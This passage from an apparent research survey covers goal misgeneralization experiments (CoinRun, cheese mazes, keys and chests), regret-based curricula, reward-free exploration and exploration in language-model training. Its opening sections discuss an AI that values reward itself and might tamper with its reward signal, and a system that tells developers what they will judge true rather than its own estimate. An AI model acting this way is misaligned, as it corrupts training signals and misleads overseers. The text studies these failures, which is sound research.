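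Full coverage also would not rule out the goal of obtaining reward itself. An agent with this goal values whatever training rewards, so its goal and the reward agree in every state it can visit. They diverge if the agent later finds a way to change the reward signal. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function could in principle prohibit all such tampering if the state records its effects. In practice, the penalty for tampering would also have to reach the agent through a signal it had not yet altered.

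*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about honesty. In its example, developers train an AI system to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. They also want to ask whether the sun was shining, which the reports do not include. Training feedback can depend only on what the developers observe, so they cannot check an answer about sunshine directly against the truth.

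An honest system would report its own best estimate. Another system could predict which answer the developers would judge to be true and give that answer. If the developers judge correctly throughout training, both systems earn full marks. Their answers differ when the developers would be mistaken, for example because a faulty instrument has misled them and the honest system can tell.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest system, even if all the feedback in training is correct. They assume that the strategy has no preference among robustly capable systems, which are those that earn the best possible score on the training objective under every change in the environment. A system that predicts the developers' judgement is robustly capable because that judgement is the score. Training under a wider range of conditions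 would therefore not exclude it.

The result rules out certainty, but it does not show how likely training is to produce either system. It also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings as well as its answers. Behavioural tests of reward seeking in large models need situations where pleasing the evaluator requires different actions from doing what the developers want, and ordinary training may contain few such situations.

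## Experiments that vary how often goal and proxy disagree

Under the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training could end with a policy that pursues the proxy if levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal are rare enough. The theorem doesn't establish whether this happens. Researchers can check this for particular agents by varying how many training levels distinguish the two, then testing the agents where the goal and proxy conflict.

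### A coin that is always in the same place

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels.

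When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually passing the coin by. It had learned to cope with new obstacles from the 100,000 levels, but those levels contained no evidence about the coin because its position never varied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

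Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Goal misgeneralization fell sharply when just 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, and it fell further as that share rose. They also measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin by accident. Even the agent trained without any randomly placed coins missed the visible coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin had at least a little influence on it.

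The training algorithm has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the return and guides the actor's learning. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different parts of the levels. It predicted much higher returns at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The actor behaved as if its goal was to move right, while the critic's predictions fitted a goal of being at the wall.

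### Proxies that survive some disagreement

In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

A likely reason is that many proxies are similar. When the cheese is often a few squares from the corner, an agent that runs to the corner and stops there loses a lot of reward, but an agent that goes to that part of the maze and then looks for cheese still succeeds in every training level. Training can therefore penalize one proxy in most levels without ever penalizing a slightly different one.

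In their keys-and-chests task, the proxy, collecting keys, is a means to the true goal, opening chests. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in a corner of the screen.

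### Three tasks with a controlled share

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares of distinguishing levels on three tasks. The first is the maze with cheese in the top-left corner. The second, Cheese on a Dish, adds a dish that usually shares a square with the cheese. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either one, but only the cheese gives a reward. In the third, Keys and Chests, most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. In those levels, a mouse that overvalues keys opens its chests later, which lowers its discounted return.

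The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. After training, the researchers tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. For ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, these are the approximate shares at which agents began to pursue the true goal reliably:

| Task | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the corner | 10% |
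| Keys and Chests | collect keys | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the dish | 1% |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | go to the end | 2% or less |

The CoinRun figure is only an upper limit because Langosco and colleagues tried no share between 0 and 2%.

With smaller shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels they earned little true reward but scored highly on the proxy, so they could still find their way around.

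The agents had also trained on many mazes that could have corrected them. Each run in the two cheese tasks lasted 200 million steps, in batches of 256 mazes with 128 steps per maze, or about 1.6 million mazes in all. When 1% of mazes had the cheese away from the corner, a run included roughly 16,000 of them, and the mouse still learned to go to the corner. By the earlier calculation, about 300 mazes at this share would give a 95% chance of including at least one that separates the two rewards. The data contained far more of these mazes than were needed to tell the rewards apart, but training did not make enough use of them.

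Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with a share of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough to match most of the regret-based methods at 200 million.

### Comparing the thresholds with the theory

The theorem applies when the share α of distinguishing levels is at most ε, the loss of average return allowed in training. The experiments suggest how large ε may be in practice. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, a mouse that reaches the cheese in 20 moves has a return of 0.98. Ignoring the cheese in 1% of mazes therefore lowers average return by at most 0.01, about as much as taking ten unnecessary moves in every maze.

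In Cheese in the Corner, training tolerated a loss of about 0.01 but not one of about 0.1. If the theorem's condition were the whole explanation, ε would lie between these two numbers, and between 0.001 and 0.01 in Cheese on a Dish. The improvement with longer training fits this explanation, since more training should make ε smaller.

But nobody measured ε separately, so the thresholds do not test the theorem. Another experiment shows that failure depends on more than the reward lost by pursuing the proxy. The network receives the maze as a stack of grids, and in the main version of Cheese on a Dish, six grids showed the dish and one showed the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a single grid for the dish, ordinary training was somewhat robust even at small shares. Adding more dish grids made it much more likely to fail.

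The extra grids only make the dish easier for the network to learn. They change neither the mazes nor the rewards, so an agent that ignores the cheese loses the same amount of reward in both versions. A 2% share was enough in CoinRun, but it may not be enough elsewhere. The safe share depends on how readily the network learns the proxy, which is hard to know in advance.

### Choosing levels by their regret

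Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested two practical versions of minimax regret training, in which an adversary picks the levels.

Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new random levels, lets the agent play them without learning, and estimates the regret on each. A new level can replace one in the buffer that has lower regret. In other rounds the agent trains on levels from the buffer, and PLR updates their regret estimates. A maze with the cheese away from the corner may come up only once at random, but PLR can replay it for as long as the mouse keeps ignoring the cheese.

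ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) does the same, but after the agent trains on a level, it also makes a copy with twelve small random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. It keeps the copy if the copy's regret is high. *TRACED* (2025) describes this as evolution with regret as the measure of fitness. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level that ACCEL had already found.

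Both methods require the best possible return in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two estimates. The practical one subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has ever achieved there. The other uses the exact best return, which a program can calculate in these small mazes. For the cheese, the program finds the shortest path, and for Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

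The adversaries trained the agent on distinguishing levels more often than random drawing would have, with one exception in Keys and Chests. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods led to correct behaviour when distinguishing levels made up 1% of those drawn, where ordinary training failed, and some did so at even lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust at every share above zero in all three tasks. At the lowest share, 0.00001, it would draw only about 16 distinguishing levels in a whole run of either cheese task, so nearly all the distinguishing levels the agent trained on must have been replays or edited copies.

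The other combinations each failed below some share of distinguishing levels, and PLR with estimated regret was the least robust. When distinguishing levels are very rare, the adversary has few of them to replay.

When the random generator produces no distinguishing levels, ACCEL's success depends on what its edits can change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a version whose edits could move the cheese to any free square, or make either the keys or the chests scarce. It still filled its buffer with distinguishing levels, and could then prevent goal misgeneralization. In another version, the last edit made each level distinguishing only with the same small probability as in the training distribution. This version did worse than the main one because most edits to a distinguishing level turned it back into an ordinary one.

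They also changed the adversary's objective from high regret to low return, which the theory predicts will fail. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the buffer had cheese that the mouse could not reach, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The resulting agents performed badly even on ordinary levels.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ordinary training did better than ACCEL with estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to bias in the estimate. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent is unlikely to earn a high return there by chance. Suppose the best possible return in a level is almost 3, but the agent usually earns 1 and has never earned more. Its true regret is almost 2, but the estimate is zero, so ACCEL discards the level and fills its buffer with edited copies of less useful ones.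 With exact regret, ACCEL did well on the same task.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in mazes with a key and a door. In most random mazes the agent can walk straight to its target, but in a few the door blocks the way and the agent must fetch the key first. An estimate based on the best return so far requires at least one good attempt, which the agent is least likely to make in the hardest mazes.

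Their alternative uses the critic's predictions $V(s_t)$ for the states along the agent's path. If the environment is deterministic and the predictions are correct for the current policy, then

$$\text{regret}\;\ge\;\max_t\Bigl(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^t V(s_t)\Bigr)-V(s_0).$$

The bracket is the reward the agent has collected by step t plus the reward its policy is expected to earn from there. Suppose the expected total is 0.2 at the start, but by luck the agent comes close to the key, where the expected total is 0.7. An agent with an optimal policy could have gone there on purpose, so the regret is at least 0.5, even if the first agent then leaves and earns nothing. Mead and colleagues based a score on this idea and found that it improved every level-selection method they tried it with.

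A score that relies on the critic may be less suitable for catching proxy goals, since the critic can misgeneralize too. *PACE* (2026) describes one common score as the highest return so far in a level minus the critic's prediction at the start. Suppose a mouse once reached the cheese by chance, for a return of 1, but now always runs to the corner and earns nothing. If the critic responds only to the corner and predicts 0.95, the score is 0.05, even though the true regret is close to 1. The critic in CoinRun similarly ignored the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting the agent's measured average return instead.

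Other scores favour levels that the agent sometimes solves. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, which makes for efficient practice. But if the mouse finds the cheese in 1% of attempts because it nearly always runs to the corner, the score is only 0.0099. Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to exclude impossible levels. That rule would also exclude a maze in which the mouse goes for the corner every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that no one had studied how p(1 − p) affects goal misgeneralization.

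### Which goal an agent learns when several fit

When training never separates two goals, which one the agent learns can depend on details a designer is unlikely to consider. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the line blocked its way to the gem. The agent seems to have preferred colour over shape.

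Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and proposed a different explanation. The network receives images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line from either channel alone. If it uses the green channel, a green line looks the same as the yellow line from training.

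Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested groups of 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. On a plain black background, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. Their preferences between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the gem over a red line, so chance played a large part in which goal an agent appeared to pursue. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

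In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young look for regularities across many training histories. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Some agents had a single goal, such as a red cross, and others switched to a second goal after 3 million steps. Of the 298 agents, 190 also trained in mazes with a second object that gave no reward. Brown and Young then tested each agent for 100 episodes on each of 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

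The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Giving each object a single score, fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs, was enough to predict the agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the wall colour, had the weakest.

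Goals from the first stage of training persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain this with a small model of training. It gives every colour and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Let v be the list of values, and let g be a list with a 1 for the goal's colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. When training without a distracting object runs to completion, it changes the values to

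$$v+\frac{c-g\cdot v}{g\cdot Mg}\,Mg.$$

Here c is the value at which training on a goal stops, and $c-g\cdot v$ is how much value the goal still lacks. The matrix M, fitted to the agents' choices, determines how this amount is divided among the features. With their fitted matrix, c set to 1 and all values starting at zero, the formula gives:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
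| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.56 − 0.14 = 0.42. The second stage therefore adds 0.58 instead of 1, and about a third of that goes to red. The cross's final value is 0.25 instead of 0.67, although every maze in the second stage contained a cross.

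The model predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, or 79% when the researchers left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77% and 72%, respectively. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order had a fairly small effect overall.

These results make it less likely that an agent's goal is always due to chance, but they come from one type of network, with a single random seed for each training history. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can reverse a preference, the averages over many agents are more reliable than any single agent's result.

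### Proxies that nobody has named

An experimenter must know which proxy to test before setting the share of levels where the goal and proxy disagree. The thresholds in these experiments are therefore specific to particular pairs of goal and proxy, and the amount of variety needed to rule out every other proxy remains unknown.

Regret-based selection does not require anyone to name the proxy, and one experiment offers some evidence that it helps in situations not seen in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the training levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy to mazes with the cheese in a region near the top-left corner, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere. Ordinary training failed for every region size they tried, while regret-based methods succeeded in some cases.

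But at a share of zero, ACCEL found distinguishing levels only because the environments were built to let it edit the position of the cheese or the balance of keys and chests. If a proxy differs from the goal only in a feature that an adversary cannot change, the adversary cannot expose the difference.

Good average results can also hide failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Some agents had blind spots, positions where they did badly even though they usually found the cheese elsewhere. The researchers could design this test because they knew that position mattered. In the yellow-line experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek discovered that the agents relied on a single colour channel only when they tried lines of other colours.

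## Experiments with agents that explore without a reward

In the maze and CoinRun experiments, the agents trained on a reward from the start. The theorems on agents that explore first and receive a reward later give no guarantee for ordinary deep networks, so only experiments can show whether those networks achieve similar results.

The experiments pose an easier problem than the theorems in one respect. A benchmark tests agents on a few rewards that people find natural, such as standing or running, instead of every possible reward, so it is closer to reward-agnostic exploration.

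### An early benchmark

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark because earlier studies had used different tasks and training methods and were hard to compare. The benchmark has four tasks for each of three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. An agent explores for 2 million steps without a task. It then gets the reward for one task and has 100,000 steps to learn it. A score of 100% means the agent does as well as one that trained on that reward for 2 million steps.

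Laskin and colleagues compared eight methods that differ only in the artificial reward they use for exploration. Some reward the agent for reaching states it cannot predict well, some for reaching states far from those it has already visited, and some for learning skills that lead to recognizably different outcomes.

The best methods scored 40–70%. When agents observed exact coordinates instead of images, starting from an untrained network worked about as well as most of the methods. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer exploration did not improve the later score and sometimes lowered it. This is surprising because in the theorems, extra data never make the guarantee worse.

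A likely reason is that the benchmark keeps the agent's networks but discards its data. In a standard agent, these networks are the actor and the critic. Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, point out that both depend on the artificial reward, which disappears when the task begins. They also gave the agent a world model, a network that predicts the outcome of each action. These predictions stay correct when the reward changes, so the agent can train for the new reward inside the model.

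With images as input, an agent that used a world model but did not explore first scored 28%. An existing method that used a world model and explored first scored 77%, and Rajeswar and colleagues' method scored 94%. The best of the original eight methods scored 39%.

When the task began, Rajeswar and colleagues always kept the world model and discarded the critic. They kept the actor only for tasks that reward gradual progress. They discarded it for the arm, which has to find a particular spot, because habits from exploration could lead the arm away from the target. The most reusable knowledge was about transitions, as in Jin and colleagues' planning phase. This knowledge carries over because the body and its surroundings stay almost the same in both phases.

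### Reusing the data

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, kept the data from exploration instead of the networks. Their framework, ExORL, collects data without a reward, labels every recorded step with the reward of a later task, and trains a new agent on the labeled data without further exploration. They describe it as an empirical test of ways to scale up the algorithms of Jin and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues. They collected data with the benchmark's eight exploration methods and with random actions, usually for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

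For the walker, one dataset was enough to nearly solve both standing and walking, though not running. Yarats and colleagues also compared exploratory data with data from an agent trained to stand. Agents trained on the exploratory data scored 106% higher on average across standing, walking, running and flipping. Replacing a quarter of the task-specific episodes with exploratory ones worked nearly as well for new tasks as using only exploratory data.

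Another dataset came from agents that received a task reward and an exploration reward together. Data from standing also helped the walker learn to walk, but data from running forwards did not help the simulated cheetah learn to run backwards. Yarats and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, since standing is part of walking, while an agent running forwards reaches very different states from one running backwards.

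Poor coverage also made the purely exploratory data less useful. The cheetah never learned to run forwards as well as an agent trained on that task, probably because exploration had collected too little data where the reward was high. With the arm, random actions produced better data than any of the eight exploration methods, which had spent too much time moving the arm outside its workspace. A method that prepares for every reward has to visit such places, but when data is limited, this leaves less data from the places where people put rewards.

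When Yarats and colleagues increased the number of episodes from 100 to 10,000, results generally improved for all nine exploration methods, although the gains in running levelled off before the walker reached its best possible score. Even 10,000 is far fewer than the billions of episodes in the theoretical bounds. Networks can apply what they learn in one state to similar ones, and the tests cover only a few rewards, so the results do not show that 10,000 episodes would be enough for every reward.

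### Discovering states and returning to them

An agent may discover many states and still end up with a policy that visits few of them. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, observed this in a small map with a central room and corridors to rooms on either side. They ran five earlier exploration methods, including that of Hazan and colleagues, and sampled 50 paths from a policy learned with each. Several methods had visited different regions while exploring, but each policy often concentrated on one region at a time. A reward for novelty fades as a place becomes familiar, so the agent moves on, and it may return later when its network has partly forgotten the place.

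Their own method, ROVER, looks for a single policy that keeps visiting everything. If $d(s)$ is the share of visits to state s, ROVER in its simplest form minimizes

$$\sum_s d(s)^2,$$

which is smallest when the shares are equal. It calculates the shares from a learned model of the environment. Where the model has no data, it would predict no visits at all, which would look like a perfect way to keep the sum small. Pratticò and colleagues therefore send such predictions to an imaginary extra state with its own cost. In a deliberately harsh test that kept only the latest batch of data, agents without the extra state went back and forth between the first few of five rooms, while agents with it gradually extended their coverage.

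ROVER reached every state in two small mazes much sooner than the other methods. Its final policy could cover the maze again with about a tenth as many samples. However, its objective has the same weakness as entropy. With 100 states, leaving one out raises the sum only from 0.0100 to 0.0101. The sum also does not depend on which actions the agent tries. Pratticò and colleagues limited their study to simple environments with four actions and do not present ROVER as fully scalable.

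### One network for many later rewards

In much recent work, researchers train a single network to act on any new reward straight away. They often call such a network a behaviour foundation model. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this approach from earlier methods that need further training once the reward is known.

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, explain how most zero-shot methods work. A network learns a list of features φ(s) for each state and treats every reward as a weighted sum $\varphi(s)\cdot z$. If the features were forward speed and height, the weights z = (1, 0) would reward speed and z = (0, −1) would reward crouching. Training uses many different weights. For each, the network learns to predict ψ(s,a,z), the discounted sum of the features the agent will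 encounter, so the expected return is $\psi(s,a,z)\cdot z$. Like the occupancy formula, this separates the states a policy visits from the reward it earns there.

When a new reward arrives, the usual method takes a set of states $s_i$ with known rewards $r_i$ and picks the weights that minimize

$$\sum_i \bigl(r_i-\varphi(s_i)\cdot z\bigr)^2.$$

The network then acts according to these weights without further training. *I-BFM* (2026) uses this approach for a simulated humanoid that handles objects. After exploring without a reward and learning from recordings of movement, the same network can make the humanoid carry, push or kick an object when given a suitable reward.

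*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that fitting the reward well on average does not guarantee the best policy. Suppose the reward is 1 in one state out of a thousand and 0 in the others, and the features cannot express this exactly. Predicting 0 everywhere gives an average squared error of only 0.001, but the agent then has no reason to visit the rewarded state. A little training after the reward arrives can help. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that earlier work improved performance by 10–40% by adjusting the weights this way.

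A set of states with known rewards may also be unavailable. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot and Lefort, 2026) gives the example of a reward that consists of a user's reactions. The agent then has to act to find out what earns a reward, and the paper proposes using the network itself to generate this exploration.

All these networks depend on good data. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) still uses ExORL's exploratory datasets because they cover many states and actions. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that collecting such data with a real machine could be slow, expensive or dangerous. It also says its methods will probably struggle with data from, for example, a robot that can only make a few movements. Grigsby and colleagues report that the networks also have difficulty collecting their own data because their behaviour becomes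 too narrow. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) addressed this by sending the agent where the network's predictions were most uncertain. In several tests, the agent then needed much less data than it did with other exploration methods.

### New rewards in new environments

The networks described so far learn about a single environment. Grigsby and colleagues tested a network on several, using grids of 81 coloured squares with a random reward for each square. In a fixed grid, the network adapted to new rewards within six episodes. When they trained it on several grids with the squares rearranged, it failed almost completely, because it could not distinguish the grids and learned a policy averaged over all of them.

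They therefore added a module that infers the environment from the agent's recent movements. They tested it on a simulated humanoid that had to copy recorded motions under varying wind and gravity. The error in the humanoid's joint positions was 117 when it trained and was tested without these variations. Training with them raised the error to 133, and adding the module lowered it to 122. Under conditions outside the training range, the error was 195 without varied training, 152 with it, and 146 with both varied training and the module.

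The full method, MetaBFM, can use rewards in two ways. A policy trained on rewarded tasks can respond directly to the rewards it receives, or the agent can estimate the weights z from the rewards it encounters and then act on that estimate.

Grigsby and colleagues trained MetaBFM on 10,000 variations of the walker, with different limbs, joints and friction, rewarding only walking. They then tested it on new variations with other rewards. A standard agent trained on the same reward could also stand and run, but it did not follow rewards for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch. MetaBFM kept improving on these for many episodes when it estimated the weights, but in this mode it was noticeably worse at ordinary walking than in the direct mode.

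### Exploring agents in unseen levels

Exploration can also help agents that receive their reward during training. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) studied this with ProcGen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels that includes CoinRun. They trained one agent to earn the game's usual reward and another to visit as many different states as possible in an episode. The second agent received a larger artificial reward the more a new image differed from earlier ones in the same episode.

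Both agents trained on 200 levels and then played new ones. The gap between training and test scores was much smaller for the exploring agent. The table's last two columns give the test scores of PPO, a standard algorithm trained on the reward, and ExpGen, the method that Zisselman and colleagues built on this finding.

| Game | Gap for exploring | Gap for earning reward | PPO | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
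| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% | 7.8 | 8.0 |

Zisselman and colleagues' explanation is that a reward leads to specific behaviour that an agent can memorize, while exploration is more varied. When they hid the walls and the goal, an agent with a memory still solved 85% of its 128 training mazes, presumably by recognizing each maze from the results of its movements. In new mazes it did about as well as an agent acting at random. A policy trained only to explore contains no information about the training rewards, so it cannot memorize where they were. The researchers offer this explanation as an intuitive argument, and leave open whether exploration is also less sensitive to changes in how the environment works.

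The exploring agent could not solve the games on its own. In Maze, it skillfully visited every square it could reach except the goal, even in new mazes, because reaching the goal would have ended the episode and stopped its artificial reward.

ExpGen combines an exploration policy with ten networks trained on the real reward. When enough of the networks agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent explores for a random number of steps to try to reach a situation where they agree. This raised the success rate in Maze to 83%, compared with 66% for the best earlier method, and the score in Heist to 7.4, compared with 2.4 for PPO. ExpGen scored lower than PPO in Plunder (5.5 against 7.8) and Leaper (4.0 against 4.9). Training a single agent on a mixture of the real reward and the exploration reward helped less in Maze than ExpGen did. Zisselman and colleagues also warn that exploring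 in new situations is risky where one wrong action could be disastrous.

### An exploration phase in every episode

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, use exploration only during training. Their method, Explore-Go, starts each episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then pursues the reward from wherever it ends up and learns only from this later part of the episode. It therefore practises from many more starting points, including some it would never pass through on its way to the goal.

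They illustrate the benefit with four tiny cross-shaped levels. In each, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and must go to the centre. Each level also has its own background colour, so an agent that follows only the best path can choose its action by colour alone, and it then fails when the background is white. If it practises from all four arms in every level, colour no longer predicts the right action, and the agent learns to use its position.

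In a larger test, agents had to reach a goal in a map of four rooms. They trained on 200 levels and were tested on 200 others with combinations of doorways and goal not seen in training. Explore-Go improved the test scores of two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, even though it learned from only some of its steps and the comparison counted all of them. It also did better in several robot-control tasks and in a first-person labyrinth where the agent could see only part of its surroundings.

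More exploration did not always help. Adding random moves to DQN's training data slightly improved its test score but made its predictions of future reward less accurate. Another method, which kept exploring throughout training, covered more states and actions than Explore-Go but had larger prediction errors and did worse on new levels. This happens because exploratory moves often lead to states whose value the agent has not learned, so it trains on inaccurate estimates. Explore-Go avoids this by trying to reach the goal from each new starting point and learning from what happens.

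Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate this trade-off. Most of their tasks involve reaching a particular state, and few are hard to explore. With algorithms such as PPO, their method also requires training a separate agent for the exploratory steps, which takes extra computation.

### Better skills or the right goal

A higher score in a new level can mean that an agent has become more competent there or has stopped pursuing a proxy. Most of these studies measured only success at the task.

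| Study | Source of the final goal | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|
| Laskin and colleagues; Rajeswar and colleagues | reward given after exploration | speed of learning a known task |
| Yarats and colleagues | reward added to the data | usefulness of the data for a known task |
| Grigsby and colleagues | rewards met during the test | skill and ability to follow a new reward |
| Zisselman and colleagues; Weltevrede and colleagues | reward during training | success in new levels |

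ExpGen scored 8.8 in CoinRun, compared with 8.6 for PPO. But the coin is always at the end of the level in the standard game, so an agent that ignored it and headed for the end would score just as well. If all ten of ExpGen's networks had learned to do this, they would agree with one another even when the coin was elsewhere, and the agent would not explore.

Explore-Go can remove some misleading cues, as the coloured crosses show, but only if exploration within a level breaks the connection that makes them misleading. In the mazes with the cheese in the corner, Explore-Go would give the mouse new starting squares without moving the cheese. Neither study tested a proxy of this kind.

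An experiment by Grigsby and colleagues comes closest to separating skill from the choice of goal. They trained MetaBFM on 45 tasks with a robot arm, then rewarded it for reaching hidden targets chosen from positions the arm had already visited while exploring. When the agent responded directly to rewards, its success rate stayed near chance, but when the same network used the rewards to estimate the weights z, it kept improving. The network therefore had the necessary skills in both cases, and the difference came from how it used the reward. On five new manipulation tasks it failed in both modes, which suggests that it lacked the skills or could not represent the tasks.

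This ability depends on receiving rewards after training. A mouse that estimated its goal in the same way could discover that entering the corner no longer brought a reward, but only if it still received one for reaching the cheese.

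## How much of the possible behaviour large-model training visits

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Here the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^1000 = 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens. A training run that sampled a trillion of them would cover one in 10^4988, so bounds that grow with the number of states are not useful here.

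Text is easier to explore than an unknown maze in one respect. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so there are no transitions to learn. Estimating transitions took up most of the episodes in reward-free exploration. The reward is still unknown. Here it is the score that a grader gives to a finished text, and the grader can be a program that checks answers, a person or another model. Training still depends on similar texts earning similar scores. If only one of the 10^5000 texts earned a reward and the others gave no clue to which one, any method would have to try about half of them on average to find it.

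When a model uses tools, some transitions become unknown again. A model that runs a command on a computer receives output it did not write, which depends on files, software and sometimes other people. To find out what follows an unusual command, someone has to run it. Training therefore has to cover both the scores of different texts and how the outside world responds to the model's actions.

### Exploration starts from what the model already writes

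Reinforcement learning starts from a base model trained to predict human text, which gives nearly all its probability to texts that make some sense. It samples responses from this model, grades them and raises the probability of the better ones. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration therefore determines which behaviour, and which motivations behind it, the reward function evaluates. The paper uses "motivations" to mean internal features that steer what a model writes, and makes no claim about feelings.

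If the base model writes a good solution with probability q, the first one takes about 1/q samples on average. That is manageable when q is one in a thousand, but takes a huge amount of computation when q is one in a trillion. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study a simplified language model that an algorithm can only sample from. They prove that the algorithm's running time must grow as the base model gives less probability to good responses. A few graded responses may contain enough information to identify a good one, but finding it still takes computation.

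The base model limits where the search starts, but training can then move the search towards behaviour that was initially rare. Suppose a hard problem requires two ideas, and the model independently produces each in one of every thousand attempts, so it produces both once in a million. Training on easier problems that need only one of the ideas might raise each probability to one half, and a quarter of the attempts at the hard problem would then succeed. This works only if the training set includes those easier problems.

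### Why rewarded answers crowd out the others

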